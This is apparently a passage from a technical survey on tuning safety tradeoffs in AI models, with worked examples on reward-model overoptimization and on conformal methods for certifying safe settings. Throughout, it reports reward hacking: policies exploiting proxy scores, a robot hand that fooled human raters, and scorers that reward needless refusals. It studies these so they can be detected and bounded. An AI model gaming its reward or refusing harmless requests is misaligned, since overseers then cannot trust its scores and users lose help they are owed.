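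Good results in several languages are evidence of transfer only if the model wasn't trained on all of those languages. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (2025) describes a model that switches between an English and a Chinese safety policy when a control token appears in the prompt. It averaged 97.45 in English and 95.13 in Chinese, but it had trained on both languages. The result shows that one model can hold two policies, but it doesn't show whether either would work in a third language.

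For merged models, the shape of the curve can depend on which safety test the developer chooses. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) mixes instruction-tuned models with the base models they came from. On ToxiGen, which tests for toxic text, safety fell as the base model's share grew, and settled at about 43 to 60 percent. On WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, scores hardly moved, and for one of the two models they stayed between 60 and 62 percent across the whole range. Merging may change a model's behavior more than its knowledge, which would explain the difference. A developer who ran only WMDP would conclude that the mixture has almost no effect on safety.

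The paper also argues that any such mixture must be at least as safe as the base model alone. Its two sweeps give some support for this, but parameter averaging doesn't guarantee it. A mixture is a new model, and on some prompts it could do worse than both models it came from.

Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evolutionary Soups* that the best mixture depends on the prompt. Risky and safe prompts have different fronts, so a mixture that suits one kind may be wrong for the other, even when the operator wants the same balance for both. On a summarization task, using the operator's weights directly as mixing proportions left up to 24.7 percent of the attainable utility unused.

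The method keeps one expert model per objective and adds a small gating network, which uses the model's activations to set the mix of experts at each layer. An evolutionary algorithm improves a population of these networks by repeatedly scoring them on fresh prompts and keeping those that add the most hypervolume. The operator then assigns a weight to each objective, and the method selects the network with the best average scores under those weights.

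Kong and colleagues prove that a weak network becomes increasingly unlikely to survive by luck as the number of rounds grows, and that selection never lowers the hypervolume on any batch of prompts. They write that the theorem "makes no claim about distribution-shifted or adversarial prompts." This limit matters because the operator uses a table of average scores to choose a network. The selected network can adapt its mixture to an unfamiliar prompt, but the network with the best safety score in the table may no longer be the safest.

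### The same number, a different level of safety

The level of safety at a given weight is often unreliable, even on familiar data. In *When Personas Become Harmful*, Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2026) trained models to discuss controversial topics in the voice of a persona, such as a strict religious conservative. The operator sets safety and faithfulness to the persona, each on a scale from 1 to 5. On Gemma 3 12B, average safety rose steadily with the safety setting, but a typical response missed the requested level by about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is more than one step of the safety setting. On Llama 3.1 8B, the error was about 0.40, and average safety hardly changed with the setting.

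Shen and colleagues also found less toxic text on a separate benchmark without personas, but they used a version of the model without the adjustable settings, so this result is not evidence that the control itself transfers.

In Teoh and colleagues' benchmark, the weights that gave one agent its best result on the hopper robot's standard reward depended on the floor, though the goal stayed the same. On an ordinary floor, the best weights favored speed, and the robot leaned forward to cover more distance. On a slippery floor, where leaning forward risks a fall, the best weights balanced speed against keeping the torso high. An operator who tuned the weights on the ordinary floor and kept them on the slippery one would be requesting the wrong gait.

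Teoh and colleagues found that several multi-objective methods beat an agent trained only on the standard reward, even when scored on that reward, which is also an argument for adjustable policies. But they picked the best of many tradeoffs separately in each test environment, so an operator gets the same benefit only by testing several settings in the new environment.

Steering strength has the same problem in a simpler form. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that activations differ greatly in size between layers and between models, so a strength that barely changes one model can overwhelm another. The paper instead sets the strength as a fraction of the current activation's size:

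new activation = activation + α × (size of activation) × (steering direction)

A value of α = 0.2 then means the same relative change everywhere, but not necessarily the same change in behavior. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that practitioners still tune the strength by trial and error.

Controls with a natural unit are easier to transfer. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a model to keep its reasoning within a length stated in the prompt, which made it possible to trade computation against accuracy on a wide range of tasks. A limit of 1,000 tokens means the same thing in mathematics and in law, unlike a safety weight of 0.8, and software can check whether the model stayed within it.

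An operator who moves a policy to a new environment has to measure its safety again. Even a statistical guarantee from the old environment usually assumes that the new data are similar. Testing only the setting in use can take fairly few prompts. If safety has dropped from 0.70 to 0.60, a test on 200 prompts from the new environment has a standard error of about 0.035, so the drop is nearly three standard errors. Checking the order of closely spaced settings takes many more prompts.

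## How reward-model overoptimization distorts the curve

A reward model can become unreliable even when the prompts stay the same. It learns from responses that predate the policy's training, which then moves the policy toward different kinds of responses. Some of these score higher than they deserve, so training makes them more common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives two examples: long, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful, and rare tokens that a model repeats because they raise its score. Overoptimization begins when the learned score keeps rising while real quality falls. In an adjustable policy, this can happen at some settings and not at others, so it can change how the settings rank as well as their values on the curve.

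### A reward model in place of people

Detecting a small decline in real quality takes many human ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead used a large reward model in place of human raters. This gold reward model, with 6 billion parameters, labeled the better response in each pair. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

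They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. To measure how far each method had moved, they used the KL divergence from the starting model, which is the average, over the new policy's responses, of

log(probability under the new policy / probability under the starting model)

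The distance d is the square root of this average. For best-of-n sampling the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 responses gives a divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4. With the starting model's average score set to 0, the gold reward followed these formulas:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly overoptimization reduces it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be accurate very close to the starting model, where its slope is infinite.

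The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For reinforcement learning, this means

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1)

The gold reward at the peak is β times the peak's distance from the starting model. At e (about 2.7) times that distance, the policy's gold reward is back to the starting model's score. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β).

In reinforcement learning, larger proxies had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so policies could train against them for longer before the true reward began to fall. The peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves it from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance. These experiments used GPT-3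 models, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may break down for systems that can actively manipulate their reward model.

Reward-model errors don't always produce a peak. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Then the expected gold gain is the proxy gain multiplied by

variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

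If the two variances are equal, half of every point gained on the proxy is real. A tradeoff curve with only this kind of error exaggerates the span but keeps the settings in the right order. The order can reverse only if the relationship between the two scores no longer holds on unfamiliar responses. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the reward model's training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

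### A monotone curve over falling safety

The numbers in this example are an illustration, not a measurement. Take α = 1 and β = 0.5, so gold safety peaks at d = 2.7, and suppose that rising weights on safety push five settings to the distances below. To keep things simple, all of the movement comes from pursuing the safety score, and the proxy score equals d. (Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores eventually grow roughly in proportion to d, though a straight line did not predict them well.)

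| Setting | Distance d | Task success | Proxy safety | Gold safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 0.62 |

A developer who sees only the proxy scores would report a perfectly ordered curve, with a rank correlation of 1. For the gold scores, the correlation is −0.3. Raising the weight improves safety up to setting 3 and reduces it after that. Setting 5, which the most cautious operator would choose, is less safe and much less useful than setting 1.

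Better optimization doesn't solve this, because it only makes the proxy scores rise more reliably. With a better reward model (β = 0.4), gold safety still falls between settings 4 and 5, but only from 1.78 to 1.70.

Hypervolume makes the problem worse because it counts the inflated scores as extra coverage. The five settings have a hypervolume of 3.24 when measured from (0, 0) with proxy safety, and the first three alone have 2.19, so the two overoptimized settings seem to add 48 percent. They add nothing when measured with gold safety, because setting 3 dominates both. A developer who compared two training runs by proxy hypervolume would prefer the overoptimized one.

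### Why the ends are more exposed

The ends of a curve are usually more exposed than the middle, partly because conflicting rewards cancel out. Suppose the policy strikes the best balance between reward and a drift penalty of strength b. If the safety and task scores follow normal distributions with the same variance σ² and correlation ρ, the distance at control weight w is given by

d² = (σ²/2b²) × [w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)ρ]

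The bracket is 1 at both ends and (1 + ρ)/2 in the middle. With ρ = −0.5, the middle setting moves only half as far as the ends. Lee and colleagues' harmlessness and helpfulness scorers agreed 26 percent of the time. Under the same assumptions, that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.69, and the middle would move about 40 percent as far as the ends. If both ends were at d = 6, well past the peak in the example, the middle would be at d = 2.4, slightly short of the peak.

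If the weight on task success stays at 1 and only the weight on safety rises, then beyond some point the distance grows with the safety weight, so most of the distortion is at the safety end.

The two scorers also limit each other's errors. Lee and colleagues' harmlessness scorer rewarded refusals of innocent questions, which a helpfulness scorer would probably have penalized. With all the weight on harmlessness, that penalty would have no effect.

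The middle of the curve can be distorted for a different reason. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shortcuts that come from the weighted sum itself, even when each reward is valid. Responses with very different strengths can get the same total, as behaviors B and C do for the file-deletion agent at equal weights, and the policy can then get stuck on one combination. Better reward models wouldn't prevent this.

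### The limit of each score depends on the others

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied overoptimization with two rewards at once. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. Instead of human ratings, they used the average of several other metrics of text quality and diversity.

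When training used either reward alone, quality first rose and then fell. A reward's proxy point is the value at which quality starts to fall. A surface fitted to predict quality from both rewards together had its highest point at a different location from the two separate proxy points, and training toward that peak gave better results than training toward the separate points. The peak is only an estimate, since none of the individual runs reached it.

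This makes an adjustable policy harder to calibrate. The mix of rewards changes with the weight, so the safety score at which real safety starts to fall probably changes too. If a developer finds that score by training on safety alone and uses it as a limit for every setting, the limit will probably be wrong for some of them. Moskovitz and colleagues tested only one pair of rewards on a small model from 2019, so it is unclear how much the right limit changes.

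### Rescoring the finished curve

A developer can test for overoptimization by rescoring the same responses with a measure that wasn't used in training. Few language-model studies with a control weight do this. The MOC results and the LambdaMix results on helpfulness and harmlessness appear to come from the same reward models used to train the policies. Lee and colleagues also used the training scorers for their main comparison, but they then found a collapsed front and the rewarded refusals using a second set of reward models.

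Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) provide a more thorough example from image generation. In *ParetoSlider*, they trained a model to move between photographs and sketches as the control weight changes. During training, PickScore, a model of human preferences, graded photorealism, and a hand-built score based on a classifier and edge statistics graded the sketches. For the test, they replaced these with CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches a description, and a vision-language model that rated how much each image looked like a sketch.

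All five settings were still non-dominated under the new scorers, with a hypervolume of 0.870. Five models trained separately at fixed weights had a hypervolume of 0.435, and only two of them were non-dominated. But CLIPScore isn't fully independent, because Golan and colleagues used it alongside PickScore in an earlier stage of training.

Their image-editing test used a more independent judge, GPT-4o, which had no role in training. The model had to balance following an instruction against preserving the original image. Again all five settings were non-dominated, with a hypervolume of 0.574. But an existing control, which adjusts how strongly the text guides the image and needs no extra training, reached 0.561 with only four settings. These hypervolumes also don't show whether the settings stayed in order.

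Golan and colleagues acknowledge that one badly specified reward can distort the whole tradeoff surface. In their example, a sketch score is high for gray images instead of drawn lines. A second judge with the same weakness would also score those images highly.

In simulated robot tasks, the true reward is known, so no judge is needed. Adikari and colleagues used LEMUR to train policies only on rewards learned from comparisons, then evaluated them on the true rewards. On the cheetah robot, these policies did about as well as policies trained on the true rewards. On the one-legged hopper, they did only 81 to 87 percent as well, even though the learned rewards were more accurate there (a rank correlation with the true reward of 0.945, against 0.710 on the cheetah).

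Adikari and colleagues also ranked the behavior of their trained policies by learned reward and by true reward, which is close to what an operator wants to know about a curve. Kendall's correlation between the two rankings was 0.94 on the cheetah and 0.91 on the hopper, but only 0.36 on the drawer-closing task. Ignoring ties, the learned rewards misordered about a third of the pairs on that task. They report returns only for the policy that did best on each objective, so their results don't show how true performance changed with the weight.

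One rival method, MORAL, learns its rewards from demonstrations and then keeps them fixed. On the hopper, its true returns peaked partway through training and then declined steadily. Adikari and colleagues plausibly attribute the decline to the fixed rewards, but MORAL also adjusts the balance between its objectives during training, which may have contributed.

### Making the score harder to exploit

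An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same task, whose disagreement can be a sign of overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) repeated the proxy-and-gold experiment with cautious scores, such as the lowest score from any member. This practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling and improved performance by up to 70 percent. In reinforcement learning, it reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for drift prevented it without reducing performance. The experiments included a version with 25 percent label noise.

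Ensembles work only where their members disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that reward models with similar results on their training data can give sharply different scores once the policy moves away from that data. But they may also make the same mistake. If each member's error has a shared part with variance s² and a separate part with variance u², averaging n members leaves an error variance of

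s² + u²/n

When the shared and independent parts of the reward models' error have equal variance, averaging five models reduces the total variance by 40 percent, and averaging more can never reduce it by more than half. If all the models learned from their data that refusals are safe, they will all overrate a refusal to discuss a harmless topic such as yogurt.

*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds the caution into a single reward model, which learns both to fit the human comparisons and to give low scores to the responses that a policy selects by using it. Those responses are the most likely to have inflated scores, but good responses of an unfamiliar kind may also get low scores. An agent that found an unusual way to be both safe and useful could lose reward for it.

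A developer can also limit the reward, a remedy covered by the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). In the five-setting example, if proxy safety were capped at 2.7, the policy would earn no extra reward for going beyond setting 3. Settings 4 and 5 would then behave much like setting 3, and the gold curve would rise and level off instead of falling. The operator would lose only settings that were worse on both objectives. But to choose the cap, the developer must know where the gold score peaks.

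Better reward models can delay the fall. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the gold score rose slowly and then fell under an ordinary reward model, while the proxy score kept climbing. With reward models that learned overall preferences and separate quality ratings together, the gold score rose throughout training. *APLOT* (2025) reports a similar steady rise for its own reward model in best-of-n sampling, on 300 prompts unlike the training data. In both cases, though, the gold score could still peak beyond the tested range.

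Collecting new comparisons during training addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model then learns about the responses the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Splitting the training into k rounds then increases the gold reward by

β × d × log k

Under the formula, four rounds at setting 5 would raise gold safety from 0.62 to 4.78. The real benefit is probably much smaller, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when rounds are too short. For an adjustable policy, the new comparisons also need to cover the whole range of weights, especially the ends, where responses have usually changed most.

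### Limiting how far training goes

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the initial policy had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold reward at any given distance from that policy, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

Early stopping works well for a single policy if someone regularly measures real quality. It is harder for a conditioned policy, because one training run produces every setting and the settings peak at different times. Stopping when the safety end peaks may leave the middle undertrained, and continuing until the middle peaks may ruin the safety end. Moskovitz and colleagues raise a similar objection for combined rewards, since each reward stops being useful at a different value. *PIRA* (2025) adds that keeping a policy close to familiar responses often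 keeps it from reaching its full potential.

More data allows a longer distance, but only slightly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model a policy that chooses among responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons, a KL budget of K, and a share p of all responses relevant to any one prompt, they prove that

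gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimization can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the proxy. If p is 1 percent, 30,000 comparisons support a distance d of about 2.5, and 300,000 support about 2.9. Aouad and colleagues also tested the general form of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in performance.

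This matters for tradeoff curves because each objective often has its own data. If the helpfulness scorer was trained on ten times as many comparisons as the safety scorer, the safety end of the curve can support less optimization. A single drift penalty for all settings does not account for that difference.

Constraints can set a separate limit for each reward. The best method in Moskovitz and colleagues' tests kept the policy as close as possible to the starting model while requiring each reward to match its proxy point. It outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and was more stable when training ran three times as long. Targets 10 percent too high or too low gave worse results. (MOC also trains toward target scores, but its targets come from the operator's weights, so they offer no protection if a scorer fails before the policy reaches them.)

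Finding the proxy points took ten training runs. Moskovitz and colleagues also developed a version that searches for them during a single run, but it still has to measure true quality repeatedly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the constraint method to a learned reward model, finding the proxy point several times and using the most conservative estimate. This is a sensible precaution for one policy, but the search may have to cover many weights for an adjustable one.

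### Judges that share the errors

Finding the peak and checking that a remedy worked both require a trustworthy measure of quality. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts whether a policy can safely train on its scores. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then used those judges to train story-writing policies. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on the fixed test, but judges that answered directly produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. One policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At that point, the policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge had a rating of 542.

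The gold judge that produced these ratings may have its own biases. Like the judges that did best, it is a Qwen3 model that answers directly, and it was trained by the same method, so it may share their preferences. A limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79 percent of the story pairs held out for testing, but people wrote all of those stories. Its agreement with people could be lower on stories from heavily trained policies, which are the ones it rated here.

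Even a small overlap in errors can hide a reversal. Suppose an independent judge in the five-setting example shares only a quarter of the proxy's error:

judge score = gold + 0.25 × (proxy − gold)

The judge scores are 1.00, 1.48, 1.69, 1.92 and 1.97, so they keep rising even though gold safety falls after setting 3. A developer who only checks whether the second judge confirms the order would conclude that nothing is wrong, but one who plots proxy and judge scores together would see them diverge as the judge's curve flattens, and would have reason to investigate.

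A judge is more likely to catch errors if it has a different base model and learned from different data. Checking the outcome directly is better where possible. For example, a program can compare the files an agent deleted with the files the user approved for deletion, and a persuasive explanation from the agent won't affect the result.

Human ratings are the most direct check on goals such as helpfulness, and a useful test can be fairly small. Raters can compare responses from the middle of the curve with responses from the safety end, without knowing which is which, and don't need to grade every setting. If they judge the middle response safer on 60 percent of 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The result is then nearly three standard errors from an even split, which would be strong evidence of a reversal.

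Human raters can be fooled too. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their experiment can't measure this kind of error because it uses the gold reward as the ground truth. Raters who see an agent's actions and the resulting files should be harder to mislead than raters who see only its final message.

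## Choosing a setting with a statistical guarantee

An operator often doesn't need the whole tradeoff curve. A company that runs the file-deletion agent may only want one setting at which the agent causes harm in at most 5 percent of tasks, with as much task success as that limit allows. If the company measures the violation rate at every setting and picks the least strict one under 5 percent, it may choose a setting whose true rate is higher. A setting can pass by luck, and the chance that at least one does so grows with the number of settings tested. Several statistical methods correct for this, and they differ mainly in how regularly they require the violation rate to change from one setting to the next.

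### Counting the next example at its worst

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, starts with a calibration set of n examples that played no part in training. The evaluator runs all of them at every setting and gives each result a loss between 0 and a known maximum B. For the file-deletion agent, the loss could be 1 if it causes harm and 0 otherwise. The rule then picks the least strict setting for which

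(n × average loss + B) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

Adding B amounts to assuming that the next, unseen example will have the worst possible loss. With 500 examples, losses between 0 and 1, and a limit of 5 percent, the measured average can be at most (0.05 × 501 − 1)/500 = 4.81 percent, which allows at most 24 violations. With fewer than 19 examples, no setting passes even if it has no violations, so the rule selects the strictest setting, whose loss must be within the limit on every example.

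The expected loss on the next example is then at most the limit, regardless of how the model works internally. The main condition on the data is that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this condition.

### Every example, not just the average

The proof starts with a hypothetical rule that uses the losses of all 501 examples, including the new one, and picks the least strict setting whose average loss is within the limit. Each of the 501 was equally likely to be the new one, so the new example's expected loss at that setting is also within the limit. The real rule assigns the new example the maximum possible loss, so it picks the same setting or a stricter one. Moving to a stricter setting can't increase the new example's loss, so its expected loss stays within the limit.

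That step requires the loss to be monotone on every example, which is a stronger condition than a monotone average. Trained policies can easily violate it. The first section described a model whose mean harmlessness never fell as the weight on harmlessness rose, although its score on one prompt fell. A developer whose average curve is monotone therefore still can't assume that conformal risk control applies.

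Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) works through their counterexample in detail. The strictest setting never causes harm, and every other setting causes harm with the same probability, independently on each example. The average curve is flat and then drops to zero, so it is monotone. With a harm rate of 10 percent, a limit of 5 percent and 100 calibration examples, a setting passes if it has at most four violations, and each risky setting has a 2.4 percent chance of passing. With ten risky settings, the chance that at least one passes is 21 percent. With a hundred, it is 91 percent, and the expected violation rate is 9.1 percent, nearly twice the limit. Neighboring settings of a real policy behave more alike than this, so the chance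 that at least one risky setting passes by luck is smaller.

Aldirawi and colleagues also bound the damage. For m settings and n independent examples, the expected loss exceeds the limit by at most

B × [√(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n × log(2m)))]

as long as the strictest setting's true average is within the limit. With eleven settings and 500 examples this comes to 6.5 percentage points, so a limit of 5 percent guarantees only 11.5 percent. With 5,000 examples it is 2.0 points, and a developer can guarantee 5 percent by aiming for about 3, if the strictest setting meets that lower limit. Extra settings cost little by comparison. At 10,000 examples, going from 100 settings to 200 raises the bound from 1.8 to 1.9 points.

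This is a worst case, and *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows when to expect better. Its guarantee depends on stability, which is how little the result changes when one example is added to or removed from the calibration set. If each loss changes smoothly with the setting and the average loss falls through the limit at a clear slope, the excess over the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. This rate is not guaranteed if the average loss stays close to the limit over a wide range of settings.

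A cruder fix is to replace each example's loss at a setting with its largest loss at that setting or any stricter one. This makes every loss monotone and restores the original guarantee, but it can reject many settings that meet the limit. Suppose a policy causes harm on 3 percent of examples at each of eleven settings, independently, and the limit is 5 percent. All eleven settings meet the limit, but after the replacement the average loss is 28 percent at the loosest setting and already 5.9 percent at the second strictest, so only the strictest can pass.

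### Testing the settings one by one

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) drops the assumption. For each setting, the evaluator computes a p-value, which bounds the probability of a result this good if the true violation rate were above the limit. The method certifies a setting only if its p-value is small enough. In the simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, the p-value must be at most the allowed error probability divided by the number of settings.

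Fixed-sequence testing usually does better. The evaluator chooses an order before looking at the data, normally from strictest to loosest, tests each setting at the full error probability, and stops at the first failure. A bad order makes the method certify fewer settings, but it doesn't make the certificates less reliable.

The table compares these rules for 500 yes-or-no losses, a limit of 5 percent and eleven settings. The two tests also use an error probability of 10 percent. The last two columns give the chance that a single setting passes its own check.

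| Method | Most violations allowed | True rate 4% passes | True rate 6% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 24 | 85% | 15% |
| Fixed-sequence testing | 18 | 38% | 1% |
| Bonferroni correction | 13 | 6% | under 0.1% |

As the third column shows, Learn then Test often rejects a setting that is safe enough, and only more data can remedy this. In return, it gives the operator a stronger guarantee. Conformal risk control limits an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, and *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) warns that the setting chosen from one particular set can still exceed the limit. With Learn then Test, there is at least a 90 percent chance that every certified setting is within the limit. The operator can therefore choose any of them, such as the one with the highest task success on the same data.

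The tests can also enforce two competing limits, such as 5 percent harm and 20 percent needless refusals, by certifying only settings that meet both. An adjustable policy probably needs both limits, since its strictest setting may meet the harm limit by refusing everything.

A test that begins at the strictest setting may stop immediately and certify nothing if overoptimization has made that setting less safe than its neighbors. The evaluator can guard against this by starting from several points and dividing the error probability among them.

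### Starting from a policy known to be safe

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) also searches from the strict end, but compares the corrected average with the limit instead of computing p-values. In the counterexample above, this search leaves the harmless setting only if the next one passes by luck, which has a 2.4 percent chance however many settings there are. The general guarantee has a small excess term that depends on how smoothly the losses vary and how much the chosen setting moves when one calibration example is replaced.

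Prinster and colleagues tested the search on medical answers from which software removes doubtful claims. A stricter filter can remove true claims as well as false ones, so the percentage of remaining claims that are false can rise or fall. Their method kept that percentage within every limit tested and retained at least as many true claims as Learn then Test did, often many more. Learn then Test was more cautious partly because its guarantee is stronger.

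They also apply the idea to policies directly. The operator starts with a policy known to be safe and a new one trained for performance, and the control β sets how far the agent may depart from the safe one:

probability of an action ∝ min(its probability under the new policy, β × its probability under the safe policy)

Suppose the safe file-deletion agent deletes without asking 10 percent of the time, the new agent does so 80 percent of the time, and both otherwise ask first. The combined agent deletes without asking 50 percent of the time at β = 2 and 67 percent at β = 4. At β = 8 and above, it is identical to the new agent.

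Calibration needs only data from policies already in use, at first just the safe one. The software reweights each recorded action by how much more or less likely the candidate policy is to take it, so a risky setting can be evaluated without running it. For agents that act on real systems, this is a large advantage over every method described so far. In a test where a small language model proposed molecule-like sequences, over 80 percent of proposals soon broke the design rules without the control, while the calibrated version stayed near its limits. However, computing the exact weights takes too much computation, so the experiments use approximations that the proof doesn't cover.

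### A rule outside the model

A control is easier to make monotone if the model didn't have to learn it. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) puts a rule between two models. A primary model scores the possible replies for helpfulness. If the top-scoring reply leads all the others by more than a threshold, the system sends it. Otherwise, a guardian model picks the safest of the replies within the threshold of the top score.

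Raising the threshold only adds replies to the guardian's list, so the safest reply on the list can't get worse. This holds on every example, as conformal risk control requires. But safety here means the guardian's score, and a guardian that makes mistakes could pick a newly added reply that is more harmful than its previous choice.

Overman and Bayati tested the rule on 3,552 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with two human-labeled replies per prompt. They kept only prompts where the reply people found more helpful was not the safer one. GPT-4.1 was the primary model. The guardian was a rule that read the dataset's severity labels, from 0 to 3, so it never misjudged severity. The table averages 30 trials, each with 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing. The limit applies to average excess severity, which is how much worse the chosen reply is than the safer one. A limit of 0.30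 could therefore mean that 30 percent of replies are one level worse or that 10 percent are three levels worse.

| Limit | Excess severity | Matches the more helpful reply | Guardian decides | Gain over random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% | |
| 0.60 | 0.571 | 47.5% | 19% | 1.2 points |
| 0.50 | 0.482 | 44.3% | 36% | 2.8 points |
| 0.40 | 0.379 | 39.3% | 52% | 3.3 points |
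| 0.30 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 72% | 3.7 points |
| 0.20 | 0.161 | 27.0% | 82% | 2.8 points |
| 0.10 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 92% | 1.5 points |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 15.6% | 100% | |

Average severity stayed within every limit, and both scores changed monotonically across all six limits. But at the limit of 0.40, the standard deviation across trials was 0.064, so roughly a third of the trials probably exceeded it. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the average.

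The last column compares the rule with sending prompts to the guardian at random, at the same excess severity. The rule does better, but only slightly. One reason may be that the primary model agreed with people about the more helpful reply only 51.9 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. A threshold can't add much if the scores it is applied to carry little information. The test also covers only choices between two finished replies, and Overman and Bayati note that free-form text would need specially designed losses.

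### When the calibration no longer fits

All these guarantees cover only the measured loss. If a reward model supplied that loss, the limit applies to the model's estimates. A limit on average harm also doesn't control rare disasters unless the loss gives them enough weight, and the average can be low even when one group has a high error rate. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) raises this last problem for agents that call tools, where errors in some fields are riskier than in others. If 90 percent of fields have an error rate of 3 percent and the other 10 percent, such as payment recipients, have a rate of 23 percent, the overall rate is 5 percent.

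The guarantee can fail under new conditions even if the policy stays the same. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calibrated a model that answers only when it is confident enough, with a risk limit of 10 percent. A more formal prompt template made little difference, but one that asked the model to reason first raised the risk to 20.3 percent. Recalibrating on examples with the new template lowered the risk to 6.7 percent, and a few hundred examples are enough. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the sampling temperature and numerical precision of eight small models, and found that tests under the original configuration substantially overstated the models' reliability.

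If the violation rate under new conditions is at most 3 percentage points higher at every setting, a setting chosen for a limit of 5 percent has an expected rate of at most 8 percent. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* proves a bound of this form, but an operator can't use it without knowing how large the change is.

The alternative is to keep adjusting during use, as the text-game agent in the section on tools does with its penalty. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *PromptShift-CRC*, tested this on GPT-2 continuations of prompts whose toxicity changed over time. Their software predicts a ceiling for the toxicity of each response, and a response above the ceiling counts as a violation. After each response it updates the violation rate it aims for:

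new aim = old aim + 0.02 × (target − violation)

where a violation counts as 1 and anything else as 0. With a target of 10 percent, each violation lowers the aim by 1.8 points and each response without one raises it by 0.2. After 4,000 responses the overall rate must be within about 1.2 points of the target, whatever the prompts were. A fixed calibration had 14.4 percent violations just after the prompts changed, compared with 9.5 percent for their version of the updating method. Giving more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one hardly helped.

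The same update could adjust a control weight if the strictest setting never causes a violation. But the bound applies only over the long run, so many violations can still occur in a short period after a sudden change. The update also needs feedback on each violation soon after it happens. A toxicity classifier provides this immediately, but the user of a file-deletion agent may not notice a missing file for months.
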